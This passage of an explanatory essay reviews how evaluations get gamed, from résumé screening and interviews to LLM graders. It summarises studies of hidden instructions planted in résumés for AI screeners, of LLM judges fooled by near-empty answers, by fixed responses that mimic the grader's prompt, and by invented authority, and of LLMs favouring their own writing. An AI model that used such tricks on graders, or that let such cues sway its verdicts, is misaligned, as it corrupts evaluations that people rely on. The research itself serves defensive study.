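If a screener ranked all five stronger candidates first, the weaker ones would place eighth on average, and a gain of 6.5 places would lift one of them past nearly everyone. Baxi and colleagues conclude that injected text has less effect on average when candidates differ in quality. This was true of injected praise, but an injected instruction to DeepSeek-V3.2 raised candidates by as many places in mixed-quality pools as in equal-quality ones, averaged over strong and weak candidates.

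The gains shrank as more candidates added text. With DeepSeek-V3.2 and equal candidates, they had almost vanished once eight of the ten did so, much as a ranking stays the same when everyone inflates their score by the same amount. But if only 140 of nearly 200,000 real résumés contain hidden instructions, an applicant who adds them will seldom have a rival doing the same, and the experiment found the largest gains when few candidates added text.

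These effect sizes are specific to one job, one template and two models that are no longer among the best. Years of experience are an unusually simple measure of quality. A screener that could compare projects and references might be less swayed by a single sentence, or it might be worse at detecting whether it had been misled.

### When the writing tool affects the score

Applicants who hide nothing can still gain from their choice of writing tool. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) used 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI writing tools were common. Several LLMs each wrote a new opening summary from the rest of the résumé. Each LLM then saw only its own summary and the original, both describing the same person, and chose the stronger one.

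After adjustment for measurable differences in length, tone, grammar and content, GPT-4o chose its own version about 91% of the time and the person's about 9%, a gap of 82 percentage points. The other large models had gaps of at least 67 points. Mistral-7B, a smaller model, had a gap of 28 points, and the smallest model tested didn't favour its own writing.

Statistical adjustment can't capture everything that makes a summary good, so Xu and colleagues also asked people to compare some of the pairs. Three large LLMs consistently chose their own summaries even where human annotators preferred the original. The annotators were paid study participants rather than recruiters, and each judged only 30 pairs, but their judgements make it less likely that the LLMs were simply choosing better writing.

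A model that prefers its own writing to human writing could simply prefer AI prose in general. The preference was much weaker when models compared their own summaries with another LLM's. After adjustment, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own text over that of two other models by 12 and 15.5 points, but GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's text to its own. With the annotators' choices as the standard of quality, no model significantly favoured its own text over another model's.

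Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting. The LLM chose four résumés from a pool of ten, which contained a human-written and an AI-written version for each of five people. Depending on the occupation, the versions it had written were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist. Real pools don't contain two versions of each person's résumé, so wording might matter less in them and experience more.

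Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when every applicant uses AI in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*. Eleven LLMs wrote cover letters for the same 500 pairings of a real CV with a real job advertisement, and nine of those LLMs scored every letter out of ten. The researchers could therefore compare scores for the same candidate and job when only the LLM that wrote the letter changed. The quality of the letters could still vary, so part of any difference in scores may reflect better writing.

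When the evaluators saw only the letter, Gemini 3.5 Flash's letters scored 0.45 above the average for the same candidate. Letters by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that can run on a laptop, scored 0.53 below it, a difference of almost one mark between the two tools. When the evaluators also saw the CV, the largest average advantage for any tool fell to 0.12.

Reading more of the application therefore reduced the effect of the letter's author on the marks, but the effect on rankings varied by evaluator. With the CV included, DeepSeek V3.2's rankings depended more on which model had written the letters, while for Gemini 3.5 Flash that dependence fell by almost half.

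Pagan and colleagues then measured how often weaker applicants displaced stronger ones. Adding letters from the same tool for everyone pushed about two of the 25 stronger candidates for a job out of the top 25. Under the worst combination of tools, all the stronger candidates used Llama-3.1-8B and all 25 weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2. On average, this displaced 1.8 more of the stronger candidates than when everyone used Llama-3.1-8B. Real applicants use a mixture of tools, so the usual effect of tool differences is probably smaller.

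The best predictor of a letter's mark was how closely its meaning matched the job advertisement. This had almost three times the effect of readability, the next strongest feature. Applicants assessed by an LLM can therefore still gain by echoing the advertisement, as they could with a keyword filter, but they need to match its meaning rather than its exact words. Some of this reward is reasonable, because a relevant letter ought to discuss the job.

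These preferences reward applicants for their choice of chatbot, which is weak evidence of whether they can do the work. An applicant may even benefit by accident, if they chose a chatbot for its price and it happens to match the employer's choice of software. This affects the ranking in the same way as if some applicants could game a score more easily than others. Pagan and colleagues worry most about applicants who can't pay for a subscription and so use a small local model. Free versions of commercial chatbots may reduce that disadvantage, but applicants who write their own letters could face a larger one.

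Employers have some ways to reduce the effect. When Xu and colleagues told the evaluator to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text, GPT-4o's gap over human writing fell from 82 points to 61, and LLaMA 3.3-70B's fell from 79 to 30. Combining each model with two small models and taking a majority vote brought both gaps down to 30 points or less. But replacing the two small models with coin tosses would also have reduced GPT-4o's gap, to 41 points, so a smaller gap doesn't establish that the panel was better at choosing candidates.

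### Cover letters before and after AI writing tools

An employer can learn something about an applicant from a cover letter even if its wording has no value for the job. Before AI writing tools, an applicant who discussed the details of a job advertisement had probably read it and spent time on a reply. If good workers find this easier or are more willing to do it, their letters will be better on average, as in Spence's account of costly signals.

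*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) tests this with data from Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and freelancers reply with a price and a written proposal. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from 2021 to mid-2024. An LLM scored proposals from 0 to 18, mostly on how well they addressed the particular job, and near-copies of a worker's other proposals got no credit on that criterion. The paper measures effort as the time between opening the job post and applying.

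Before ChatGPT, workers spent an average of about a minute and a half on each application. Even so, when the same worker spent longer, the proposal tended to be more closely tailored to the job. The table compares this period with the months after March 2024, when the site already had its own AI tool for writing proposals. A standard deviation is a typical difference between proposals.

| | Before ChatGPT | After March 2024 |
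|---|---|---|
| Average tailoring score | 5.2 | 7.5, or 11.9 with the site's AI tool |
| Price cut with the same effect on hiring as one standard deviation more tailoring | $26 | $15 |
| Tailoring when a worker spends longer | Higher | Higher without the site's tool, lower with it |
| Change in the chance of a five-star job for each extra point of tailoring | +1.7 percentage points | None |

The last row covers only workers who got the job. Before ChatGPT, tailoring helped predict which of them would finish it with a five-star rating, but afterwards it didn't. Time spent on the application remained nearly as predictive as before. With other information about the worker held constant, doubling that time was associated with an increase of about 3.5 percentage points in the chance of a five-star rating before ChatGPT and 3.2 afterwards. But employers can't observe this effort directly, and they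 could no longer infer it well from the letter.

Tailoring still signalled effort in proposals written without the site's tool. Those that took longer were more tailored, though the difference was smaller between proposals by the same worker. The data don't show whether some of these workers used ChatGPT elsewhere. Employers still favoured tailored proposals somewhat, even though tailoring no longer predicted good results.

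Galdin and Silbert estimate workers' ability, which they cannot observe directly, using a model of the market before ChatGPT. They then simulate the same market without written signals. In the simulation, the most able fifth of workers are hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Employers hardly lose overall, because they pay about 5% less. The simulation assumes that letters carry no information at all, which goes further than what happened on the site.

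Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the site's introduction of an AI tool in April 2023, using 5.8 million applications for jobs in internet marketing and in PHP, a programming language for websites. Only workers on certain paid plans could use the tool, and employers couldn't see who had. The researchers measured tailoring by how many distinctive words a letter shared with the job post. Using the tool raised this measure by 1.3 standard deviations, and access helped weaker writers more than stronger ones.

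Employers responded within a month. The link between tailoring and callbacks, where the employer contacts the applicant for a private chat, weakened by 52%. It weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for letters written without it. Applicants who tailored their own letters got less credit for it because others could now do so with one click. Employers who had hired on the site before gave tailoring less weight than newcomers did.

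Employers turned to work history instead. The link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which the site calculates from past jobs and reviews, grew by 22%. The link between the score and job offers didn't change significantly. A work history takes longer to build than a letter takes to write, so this shift probably made gaming harder. It also disadvantages workers without a history. In Galdin and Silbert's later data, workers who had never won a job on the site sent 21% of applications.

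Cui and colleagues found no clear change in the share of jobs that employers filled or workers completed, or in the prices workers asked. Workers' reputations may have made up for much of the information the letters had lost. These measures could also miss a change in who got the work, since a less able worker can still complete a job. Both studies concern the same website, where reviews are easy to find. An employer choosing among school leavers would have less other evidence to rely on.

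### When help with writing improves the match

Correcting the spelling in a programmer's application and pasting in a phrase from the job advertisement both count as gaming under the strict definition. But if an employer would otherwise take poor English as a sign of poor programming, correcting the spelling makes the score more accurate.

Some evidence supports this more favourable view of writing aids. Cui and colleagues cite work by Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton on a tool that mainly corrected spelling and grammar in applications. Workers who had this help found more work, and employers were no less satisfied with them. If the tool had mostly disguised weak workers, employers should have been less satisfied with the people they hired.

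Correcting a letter is different from tailoring it to a job. In Galdin and Silbert's data from before ChatGPT, employers paid more for proposals that engaged with the particular job. They did not pay measurably more for the general qualities the researchers scored, such as clear English, a professional tone and a mention of relevant skills. An applicant who uses a grammar checker still has to read the job post and decide what to say, while a tool that writes the whole letter can make someone who has barely looked at the job seem to understand it and be interested in it.

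A capable applicant who struggles to write in English may use the tool to explain a real plan for the job, while another may use it to invent one. Both letters may be fluent and specific, so an employer who wants to tell them apart could ask each applicant about the plan or check whether their past work supports it.

Workers also differ in how much they edit an AI draft. On Freelancer.com, they submitted over 75% of AI-assisted letters within a minute of clicking the button. Cui and colleagues found that when workers spent about three minutes longer than their usual time on a draft, their chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, compared with an average of 0.44%. Editing may have restored some of the information the tool had removed. Workers may also have edited more for jobs that suited them, where they would have had a better chance anyway.

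## Interviews and appraisals: when the evaluator can be persuaded

An employer who learns little from a cover letter can interview the applicant. Later, a supervisor can judge the new employee's work directly instead of counting sales or output. Human judgement is probably the oldest remedy for measures that people have learned to game, but people can try to win over whoever is judging them.

### What a supervisor can correct

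At Heinz, the food company, division managers used to earn bonuses only if earnings had risen since the previous year. They produced steady growth by adjusting the timing of shipments and paying for services in advance. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) describes this case and another at Sears, which paid car mechanics according to the profit on repairs that customers authorised. The mechanics misled customers into authorising repairs they didn't need. Those repairs raised profits just as necessary ones did, but a supervisor who knows cars can often tell the two apart.

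Baker and colleagues model a worker who earns a bonus for reaching a target. Some days effort affects the target a lot and other days hardly at all, and the worker knows which it is before starting. If a unit of effort raises the chance of a valuable contribution by one point, it raises the chance of reaching the target by $\mu$ points, where $\mu$ averages 1. Let $\beta$ be the bonus as a fraction of what the contribution is worth. The worker then puts in $\mu\beta$ times the ideal effort, and the best fixed bonus is

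$$\beta^*=\frac{1}{1+\mathrm{Var}(\mu)}.$$

Suppose $\mu$ is 0.5 on slow days and 1.5 on busy days, and the two are equally common. The variance is 0.25, so the best fixed bonus is 0.8. The worker puts in 40% of the ideal effort on slow days and 120% on busy days, when the target is easy to reach. A supervisor who can tell afterwards which kind of day it was could get the ideal effort on both by paying 2 for reaching the target on a slow day and 0.67 on a busy one.

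A court can't enforce a promise that depends on the supervisor's impression of the day, so the worker has to trust the firm. The firm could guarantee 0.67 in writing and leave the other 1.33 for slow days to the supervisor. It will pay the extra only if keeping the worker's trust is worth more than the money it would save by not paying. If it isn't, the firm does best to guarantee a bit more than 0.67. The worker then has to rely less on trust, but the higher guarantee encourages too much effort on busy days. The written formula therefore remains useful even when the supervisor's judgement is perfect.

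Lincoln Electric, which makes welding equipment, combined the two. Workers earned about half their pay from the number of pieces they produced and half from a yearly bonus based on supervisors' ratings of qualities such as dependability and cooperation. They were more than twice as productive as the industry average. That fits the model, but one successful company can't show how much the ratings contributed.

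The model also assumes that the supervisor sees exactly how the target went wrong. In an extension, Baker and colleagues let the supervisor's ratings be biased in ways the worker can anticipate. The worker then concentrates on whatever the supervisor tends to notice, and the firm should tie less pay to the ratings.

### Lobbying and agreeing with the boss

Milgrom (1988), in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design*, explains why discretion attracts lobbying. Employment contracts usually don't compensate people for decisions their employer makes after hiring them, and if changing jobs is costly, they can't easily escape a bad decision by leaving. When a manager has discretion over such a decision, the people it affects have a reason to spend working time trying to influence it.

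If two equally suitable employees both want a transfer to the Paris office and each spends a week lobbying the manager, the company loses two weeks of work and gets no better decision. Milgrom proposes limiting managers' discretion, especially over decisions that matter a lot to employees but otherwise matter little to the organisation. Giving the transfer to whoever has worked at the company longer would save the two weeks. The same rule would be a poor way to choose a chief engineer, because the company needs someone to weigh the candidates' abilities.

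An employer can also respond by making pay depend less on supervisors' impressions. In a model by Corgnet and Rodriguez-Lara, the employer observes both a worker's output and a supervisor's impression of the worker's effort. The worker can manipulate that impression by doing less productive work and more to influence the supervisor, so the employer offers weaker incentives.

People can please an assessor by agreeing with them as well as by flattering them. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) shows how an employer who wants honest, careful advice can end up paying for agreement. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, sets out the basic model. A boss who needs to estimate something asks an employee to investigate. The employee's estimate gets more accurate with more work, but the boss can't see how much work went into it and has only their own rough estimate to compare it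 with. Since both estimates tend to be near the truth, the boss rewards the employee for coming close to the boss's own estimate.

This works as long as the employee knows nothing about the boss's estimate, because careful research is then the best way to match it. But suppose an analyst's research suggests that a project will take ten months, and the analyst hears that the boss expects six. The analyst earns most by reporting six if the rumour is certain to be right, and eight if the rumour and the research are equally good guides to the boss's estimate. Either way, the boss sees more agreement than the research supports and may take it as independent confirmation.

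Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay so that workers stay honest, even though they will then have less reason to work hard. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, reply that a well-designed contract can get both effort and honesty. One scheme along these lines would ask the analyst to report the research result and the rumour separately. The boss would combine the two reports into a prediction of the boss's own estimate, and pay the analyst more the closer the prediction was to that estimate. In the example, honest reports of ten and six give the best prediction, eight, so the analyst has nothing to gain by lying. But the boss has to know how reliable each source is, and the analyst has to admit to listening to rumours.

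Rewarding research can distort advice in other ways. *On young Turks and yes men* (Häfner and Taylor, 2022) models an adviser who is paid to investigate a project. The adviser exaggerates the size of the findings if the project is expensive and plays it down if the project is cheap. The employer's best response is to ignore extreme recommendations about expensive projects and mild ones about cheap ones.

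A boss who understood Prendergast's model would keep quiet until the analyst had reported. *Why Yes Men* objects that the bosses of real yes-men usually make their opinions clear. It suggests that these bosses may want to show dominance, or that their own superiors judge them by whether their staff agree with them. If the second explanation is right, telling bosses to hide their views won't help much, because the bosses benefit from the agreement too.

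### Hiding the assessor's identity

de Janvry, He and colleagues (2023), in *Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior*, tested whether people direct their efforts at their assessor. They worked with two Chinese provincial governments that employed 3,785 recent graduates as clerks, teachers and nurses in rural townships. The graduates had two-year contracts and most wanted permanent posts, which depended on a supervisor's assessment. Each had two supervisors, a party leader and an administrative leader, and both assigned work.

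The researchers randomly chose one of each graduate's two supervisors as the evaluator, whose score alone would count. In September 2017, they told two thirds of the graduates which supervisor had been chosen. The rest knew only that each supervisor had an equal chance. The researchers didn't tell any supervisors whether they were evaluators. The following June, both supervisors and up to five colleagues scored each graduate's work from 1 to 7.

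In the researchers' model, a graduate chooses how much effort to put into common work that both supervisors see ($X$), into tasks that only supervisor $j$ assigns or sees ($x_j$), and into flattering or doing favours for that supervisor ($u_j$). The graduate maximises

$$\alpha X+s_1(x_1+u_1)+s_2(x_2+u_2)-\text{cost of effort},$$

where $s_j$ is the chance that supervisor $j$'s score will count and $\alpha$ is the weight that supervisors give to common work. If the graduate knows the evaluator, $s_j$ is 1 for that supervisor and 0 for the other. If not, it is one half for each. Hiding the evaluator's identity therefore halves the return on pleasing that supervisor, while the return on common work stays the same.

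The table shows the effect of choosing one supervisor rather than the other as the evaluator. None of the differences in the last column is distinguishable from zero.

| Outcome | Graduate knew the evaluator | Graduate didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| This supervisor's score minus the other's | +0.31 | −0.10 |
| Share of tasks the graduate said this supervisor assigned | +3.1 percentage points | −1.5 |
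| Chance that the graduate's most important task came from this supervisor | +7.2 percentage points | −1.5 |

The first figure counts the evaluator's advantage twice, because it compares a supervisor's lead when chosen as evaluator with the same supervisor's lead when the other was chosen. Known evaluators scored graduates about 0.16 points higher on average than the other supervisor, a small gap on a seven-point scale. But an extra point from the evaluator was associated with about a 7-percentage-point higher chance of a permanent post, while the other supervisor's score made no clear difference.

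When graduates knew their evaluator, about two thirds of their supervisors didn't find out their own role until they had finished scoring. The gap was almost the same among these supervisors, which suggests that evaluators weren't kinder just because they knew their role, which some had probably learned from the graduates.

When graduates didn't know who would evaluate them, their colleagues scored them 0.22 points higher, about the same as the difference between graduates of four-year and three-year colleges. The supervisor who wasn't the evaluator also scored them 0.22 points higher, while the evaluator's score barely changed. The graduates earned 49 yuan (2.3%) more a month because of bonuses for things like attendance and overtime. Among nurses, the difference was about 116 yuan, equivalent to almost six extra night shifts a month, but this estimate is rough because it is based on only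 193 nurses.

Colleagues rated generously, putting the average graduate in the top tenth of the organisation 71% of the time. This makes the level of their scores hard to trust, but they had no obvious reason to be more generous to one randomly chosen group than to the other. About a quarter of the graduates dropped out of the study, mostly because they or their supervisors changed jobs, and dropout rates were similar in both groups.

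It is less clear how much of the graduates' behaviour was gaming. In the model, an hour spent on the evaluator's own tasks is worth as much to the organisation as an hour of common work, so the organisation gains only if people spend less time on flattery and favours. Colleagues' scores might have risen partly because graduates shifted to work that colleagues could see. The higher pay is better evidence that they also did more useful work in total.

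The evidence of flattery is indirect. Fifteen percent of graduates said handling relationships with supervisors was the hardest part of the job, and hiding the evaluator's identity reduced that share by 3 percentage points. Graduates who knew their evaluator also scored 0.19 points higher if the two came from the same county. This advantage disappeared when graduates didn't know who their evaluator was. Supervisors could recognise someone from their own county in either case, so de Janvry and colleagues attribute the advantage to the graduates' efforts to win them over rather than to spontaneous favouritism.

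Hiding which supervisor would decide therefore seems to have reduced gaming rather than just spreading flattery across both supervisors. But the method suits organisations where two people can judge the work about equally well. If one supervisor sees far more of the work, giving the other an equal chance of deciding could make the assessment less accurate.

### Selling oneself in an interview

An interviewer has an hour or so with someone who has prepared to make a good impression. Psychologists call attempts to influence how the interviewer sees the candidate "impression management". *Impression Management and Faking in Job Interviews* (Bourdage, Roulin and Levashina, 2017) gives examples such as flattering the interviewer, talking up one's abilities and making excuses for past mistakes.

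A structured interview limits this by asking every applicant the same questions and scoring the answers on a fixed scale. An interviewer might ask for an example of resolving a disagreement at work, then give up to five points for specific details about what the applicant did. In an unstructured interview, the same applicant could spend ten minutes talking with the interviewer about their shared interest in sailing.

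Several meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have estimated how much impression management raises ratings. *Impression Management and Interview and Job Performance Ratings* cites one by Levashina and colleagues that found a correlation of 0.26 between self-promotion and ratings in structured interviews, and 0.13 for tactics aimed at the interviewer, such as flattery. If these correlations were entirely causal, an average applicant who promoted themselves one standard deviation more would move from the middle of the ratings to about the 60th percentile. The same increase in flattery would move them to about the 55th.

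Barrick, Shaffer and DeGrassi (2009), in *What You See May Not Be What You Get*, found a correlation of 0.47 for impression management in interviews generally, which corresponds to the 68th percentile. Comparing this with Levashina's figures doesn't show how much structure helps, because the two analyses grouped tactics differently and drew on different studies. But Barrick and colleagues also compared interviews with different degrees of structure, and concluded that self-presentation affects unstructured interviews most. Fixed questions and scoring therefore appear to reduce the effect of impression management without eliminating it.

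Some of what remains may be legitimate. *An Investigation of Situational and Dispositional Antecedents of Faking Intentions* distinguishes faking from honest impression management, in which applicants stress qualifications they really have. It cites studies in which up to 99% of applicants used one or the other. A question about past achievements practically requires self-promotion, and an applicant with more achievements has more to describe. We can't tell from a correlation with ratings whether applicants described real achievements or invented them.

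Supervisors have more time than interviewers to check what people claim about themselves. *Impression Management and Interview and Job Performance Ratings* finds that people use impression management more in interviews than on the job, and that self-promotion works better there. Someone who claims to be good with spreadsheets can impress an interviewer, but a supervisor will soon see how good their spreadsheets are.

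Structure also has drawbacks. An interviewer who must stick to the script can't ask the unexpected question that would expose an invented project, or explore an unusual strength that the scoring scale leaves out. Applicants who learn the questions in advance can rehearse their answers. In *Selling and Smooth-Talking*, Wilhelmy, Kleinmann and colleagues (2017) coded videos of 153 selection interviews and observed that interviewers also use conversation to present the employer well and put applicants at ease. A rigid script leaves less room for this. Employers could keep some of the benefits of freer conversation by allowing follow-up questions about the facts while still scoring every answer on the same scale.

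### How much to leave to judgement

The interview studies and the Chinese experiment both support keeping human judgement but making it harder for the people being evaluated to target. Neither shows that judgement is better or worse than a formula. The Chinese governments used supervisors' opinions because they had no objective measure that covered all the graduates' work, and someone still has to judge the answers in a structured interview.

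Several assessors can help if their biases differ. Baker and colleagues give the example of a university lecturer seeking promotion, who can neglect teaching if the only assessor cares just about research. This is riskier before a committee whose members value different things. But a second assessor can also prompt more gaming. At the Swiss banks, loan officers proposed higher ratings when a colleague had to approve them.

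As an organisation grows, its evaluators may also lose the close knowledge that makes their judgement useful. Baker and colleagues describe a composite law firm, based on a consultant's experience, whose three founders originally divided the profits as they saw fit. They knew everyone's work and could usually persuade unhappy partners that the division was fair. When the firm grew, an elected committee took over and began to use figures such as billable hours and fees collected. It didn't publish any weights because it feared that partners would work to the formula. The partners then complained that the committee knew too little about their work to judge it and that the system wasn't objective enough.

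## Language models as graders: what still moves the score

Like the law firm's committee, testing companies turned to things they could count because people take a long time to read essays. An LLM grader can take account of what a text means, which makes some old tricks useless and new ones possible.

### Essay scorers that counted

Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, explains how e-rater, an engine from the American testing company ETS, scored essays. It treated long and rare words as a sign of good vocabulary, and the number and length of paragraphs as a sign of good organisation. It then added up these signals, weighting them to match human readers' scores.

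In 2014, Perelman and three students wrote a program that produces gibberish with the right surface features. One of its essays included the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." On a practice site for the GRE, a US graduate school admissions test, 16 of 38 of the program's essays got the top score of 6. Fourteen of those 16 were 950 to 999 words long, just under the scoring engine's limit.

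ETS later updated e-rater to flag essays from this program, but most of them still scored between 3 and 5 points. Perelman, a critic of automated scoring, objects that no student could run the program in an exam. But students can memorise rare words and pad their paragraphs, which the flag would probably miss.

Other early studies measured which features made a scorer easy to fool. In *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Susceptibility of Automated Scoring Engines*, an ETS patent filed in 2014, Higgins, Bejar and colleagues (2019) altered real answers to ten questions and had three engines rescore them. All three engines gave some extra credit for words copied from the question. One engine was much weaker than the others, and on four questions the most effective mix of repetition, copied words and academic vocabulary raised its scores by more than a point on average.

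A more flexible scorer can be easier to fool. Ding, Riordan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't take "nswvtnvakgxpm" for an answer*, tested two short-answer scorers on 25,000 nonsense answers. One counted words and letter sequences, and the other was a neural network. The network agreed better with human markers on real answers, but it rejected only 53% of the nonsense, compared with 77% for the simpler scorer. The simpler scorer still gave full marks on a chemistry question to the string in the paper's title, partly because correct answers often contain the letters "kg". Removing letter sequences made it harder to fool, but such changes often made it less accurate on real answers.

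Neural scorers could also stop rewarding a feature that older scorers rewarded and still fail to recognise nonsense. In *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat!* (2020), one neural scorer took marks off for rare words, which had raised e-rater scores, but gave a gibberish essay 18 out of 30.

### How a language model produces a score

An LLM grader generates its verdict like any other reply to a prompt. In single-answer grading, it receives one text and returns a mark, such as 7 out of 10. The prompt may also include a correct answer or a list of criteria. In pairwise grading, it receives two answers labelled A and B and names the better one, or calls a tie if the instructions allow it. Many prompts instruct the model to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

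The model picks each word according to probabilities, so it may reach different verdicts on the same prompt, and a study of bias should allow for this. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) subtract the share of verdicts that change when they resend the original prompt from the share that change when they add an irrelevant cue. If the cue changes ten verdicts in 100 and repetition changes four, the excess is six in 100.

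### Length, formatting and order

Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, cite an earlier neural scorer that gave answers an average of 0.93 points more on a six-point scale when their text was duplicated. They repeated the test on their own company's scorer, which uses GPT-5 models to look for relevant behaviour in students' answers about workplace and classroom dilemmas, and a formula to turn the findings into a score from 1 to 5. Across 545 answers, duplication lowered the average score from 3.11 to 2.82. Restating the scenario made answers 77% longer but barely changed the average.

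When Walsh and Ivan added a stock sentence promising to be respectful, non-confrontational and non-judgmental, the average score rose slightly, by 0.17 points. Test takers already prepare text of this kind. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (2025) includes an essay template with blanks for the topic. A grader that ignores length but rewards suitable content still gives people a reason to memorise suitable-sounding phrases.

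General-purpose graders vary more in their response to length. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five LLMs 50 pairs in which one answer was a wordier version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, so that a fair judge would call a tie. Llama 3.3-70B chose the longer answer 44 percentage points more often than the shorter one, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 40 points more often. GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 chose the shorter answer 12 points more often. When Soumik instead cut answers off partway, all five models nearly always chose the complete one, so those that had favoured the less wordy answers weren't just choosing whatever was short.

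Newer judges seem to have moved further in this direction. Lukassen and colleagues had seven LLMs compare 500 pairs of answers to maths and science questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, while all five models from 2026 punished it, sometimes so strongly that padding the better answer made them choose the worse one. This is still a bias, but writers can't raise their scores by padding. It mostly hurts people who write good but wordy answers.

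Formatting had a larger effect than length in Soumik's tests. When two answers had the same content, four of the five models strongly preferred the one with markdown, such as headings, bold type and bullet points. The gap ranged from 40 points for Llama to 76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but was 10 for GPT-4o. Because headings can make an answer easier to read, two people also judged 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, compared with 73% to 97% for the four models. The size of this difference is uncertain because the comparison used so few pairs and only two people.

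Formatting has little effect on a grader's choice when one answer is clearly more correct than the other. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) took right and wrong answers to 500 maths problems, added professional-looking equations and headings to the wrong ones, and left the right ones plain. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer 97.6% of the time, and Gemma 4, a much smaller model, 91.2% of the time. Formatting therefore matters most when the answers are about equally good, which is common when the competitors are similar.

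The order of the answers matters much less than it used to. When Lukassen and colleagues swapped the two answers in 439 pairs, the excess was 37 and 21 verdicts per 100 for the two judges from 2024, and at most 6 for those from 2026. Soumik found almost no effect of order in any model, but that test used pairs of identical answers, which a judge can easily recognise as a tie. Yin and colleagues used 500 pairs of real chatbot answers, and even Claude Opus 4.6 gave inconsistent verdicts on 12.6% of them when the order changed. Some of those may have been close calls that would also have changed on a second run. An evaluator can remove the effect by asking in both orders and calling a tie if the verdicts disagree, though this doubles the number of judgements.

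### Confidence, citations and emotion

Yin and colleagues also tested tone, using questions that often attract false answers. They rewrote wrong answers to sound certain and right answers to sound hesitant. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer 99% of the time, and the two other judges did so about 92% to 93% of the time. Tone may matter more when the facts are less clear. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites a study in which LLM judges penalised expressions of uncertainty and people did not.

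Made-up authority misled the graders far more than a confident tone did. When the wrong answers came with invented studies, institutions and scholarly jargon, Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy was 78.8% and Gemma 4's was 51%, about the level of guessing. Both tests drew on the same collection of questions, so question difficulty is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Lukassen and colleagues found the opposite reaction in judges from 2026, which tended to disfavor a better answer when it included an invented citation. Some of these citations were implausible and added to answers that didn't need them, whereas Yin and colleagues worked theirs into the argument. How plausible and relevant a fake citation is may affect whether it raises or lowers the score. Neither study used real citations, so we don't know whether these judges can tell them from fake ones.

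Emotional language also remains a problem. Lukassen and colleagues rewrote answers in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, which affected newer LLMs at least as much as older ones. It also swayed a new kind of judge that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. The typical accuracy of these judges fell from 99% to 42% when the better answer was the emotional one. However, the two answers in each pair originally differed only in clarity and coherence, and the rewriting may have made the better one less clear, so the judges may have been partly right to change their verdicts.

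### Answers with nothing in them

Language models that can follow an argument sometimes accept answers that don't contain one. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested ten almost empty responses on several judges. GPT-4o accepted answers containing only punctuation, such as a colon, as correct up to 35% of the time. Two large open models, LLaMA3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, accepted the phrase "Thought process:", with nothing after it, in 60% to 90% of cases.

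Some older judges failed in a similar way. *Judging the Judges* (2024), an earlier paper that shares Soumik's title, tested several LLM judges on answers consisting only of "Yes", "Sure" or a repetition of the question. Llama-2 70B marked many of them correct, though it agreed fairly well with human markers on ordinary answers. The paper hypothesizes that most judges can spot a plausible mistake, such as the wrong author of a book, by comparing it with the correct answer in the prompt. A reply like "Yes" gives the judge nothing to compare, and the paper suggests that the judge may sometimes grade the correct answer instead.

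An answer can also exploit the layout of the grader's prompt. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) achieved high win rates with a fixed response unrelated to the question. Part of the response imitated the grader's instructions, which could make the grader misidentify where the answer ended. A scorer that only counts words isn't vulnerable to this, because it doesn't follow instructions.

### Do stronger graders have fewer weaknesses?

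In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared 18 judges on the same altered texts. For each cue, they measured how many of a judge's originally correct verdicts became wrong. The table shows four of the judges. GPT-3.5 Turbo is the oldest, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason before answering, and Kimi K2 is a large model that does not.

| Cue that favours the worse answer | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Kimi K2 | o4-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
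|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 66.0% | 13.0% | 30.5% | 11.2% |
| Attractive formatting | 41.1% | 12.2% | 13.7% | 22.1% |
| Assertive tone | 35.3% | 9.0% | 10.3% | 5.9% |
| Invented authority | 28.2% | 5.8% | 5.6% | 3.1% |
| First position | 52.8% | 25.4% | 9.1% | 9.6% |
| All twelve cues tested | 35.2% | 12.4% | 12.3% | 10.2% |

All of these biases are smaller in the stronger models, but not evenly so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most resistant overall, but of the three newer models it was the most easily swayed by formatting.

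These percentages overstate the damage in one way, because they ignore wrong verdicts that became right. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by only about two percentage points. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the counts were 1,087 and 118, and accuracy fell by more than 21 points. Most of Claude's changes may therefore have been ordinary inconsistency.

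The percentages may also be too low. Zhou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro check the rewritten pairs and dropped those where it no longer agreed with the original human preference. This removed rewrites that had really changed which answer was better, but it would also have removed any that fooled Gemini, so weaknesses that strong models share would be partly missing from the test.

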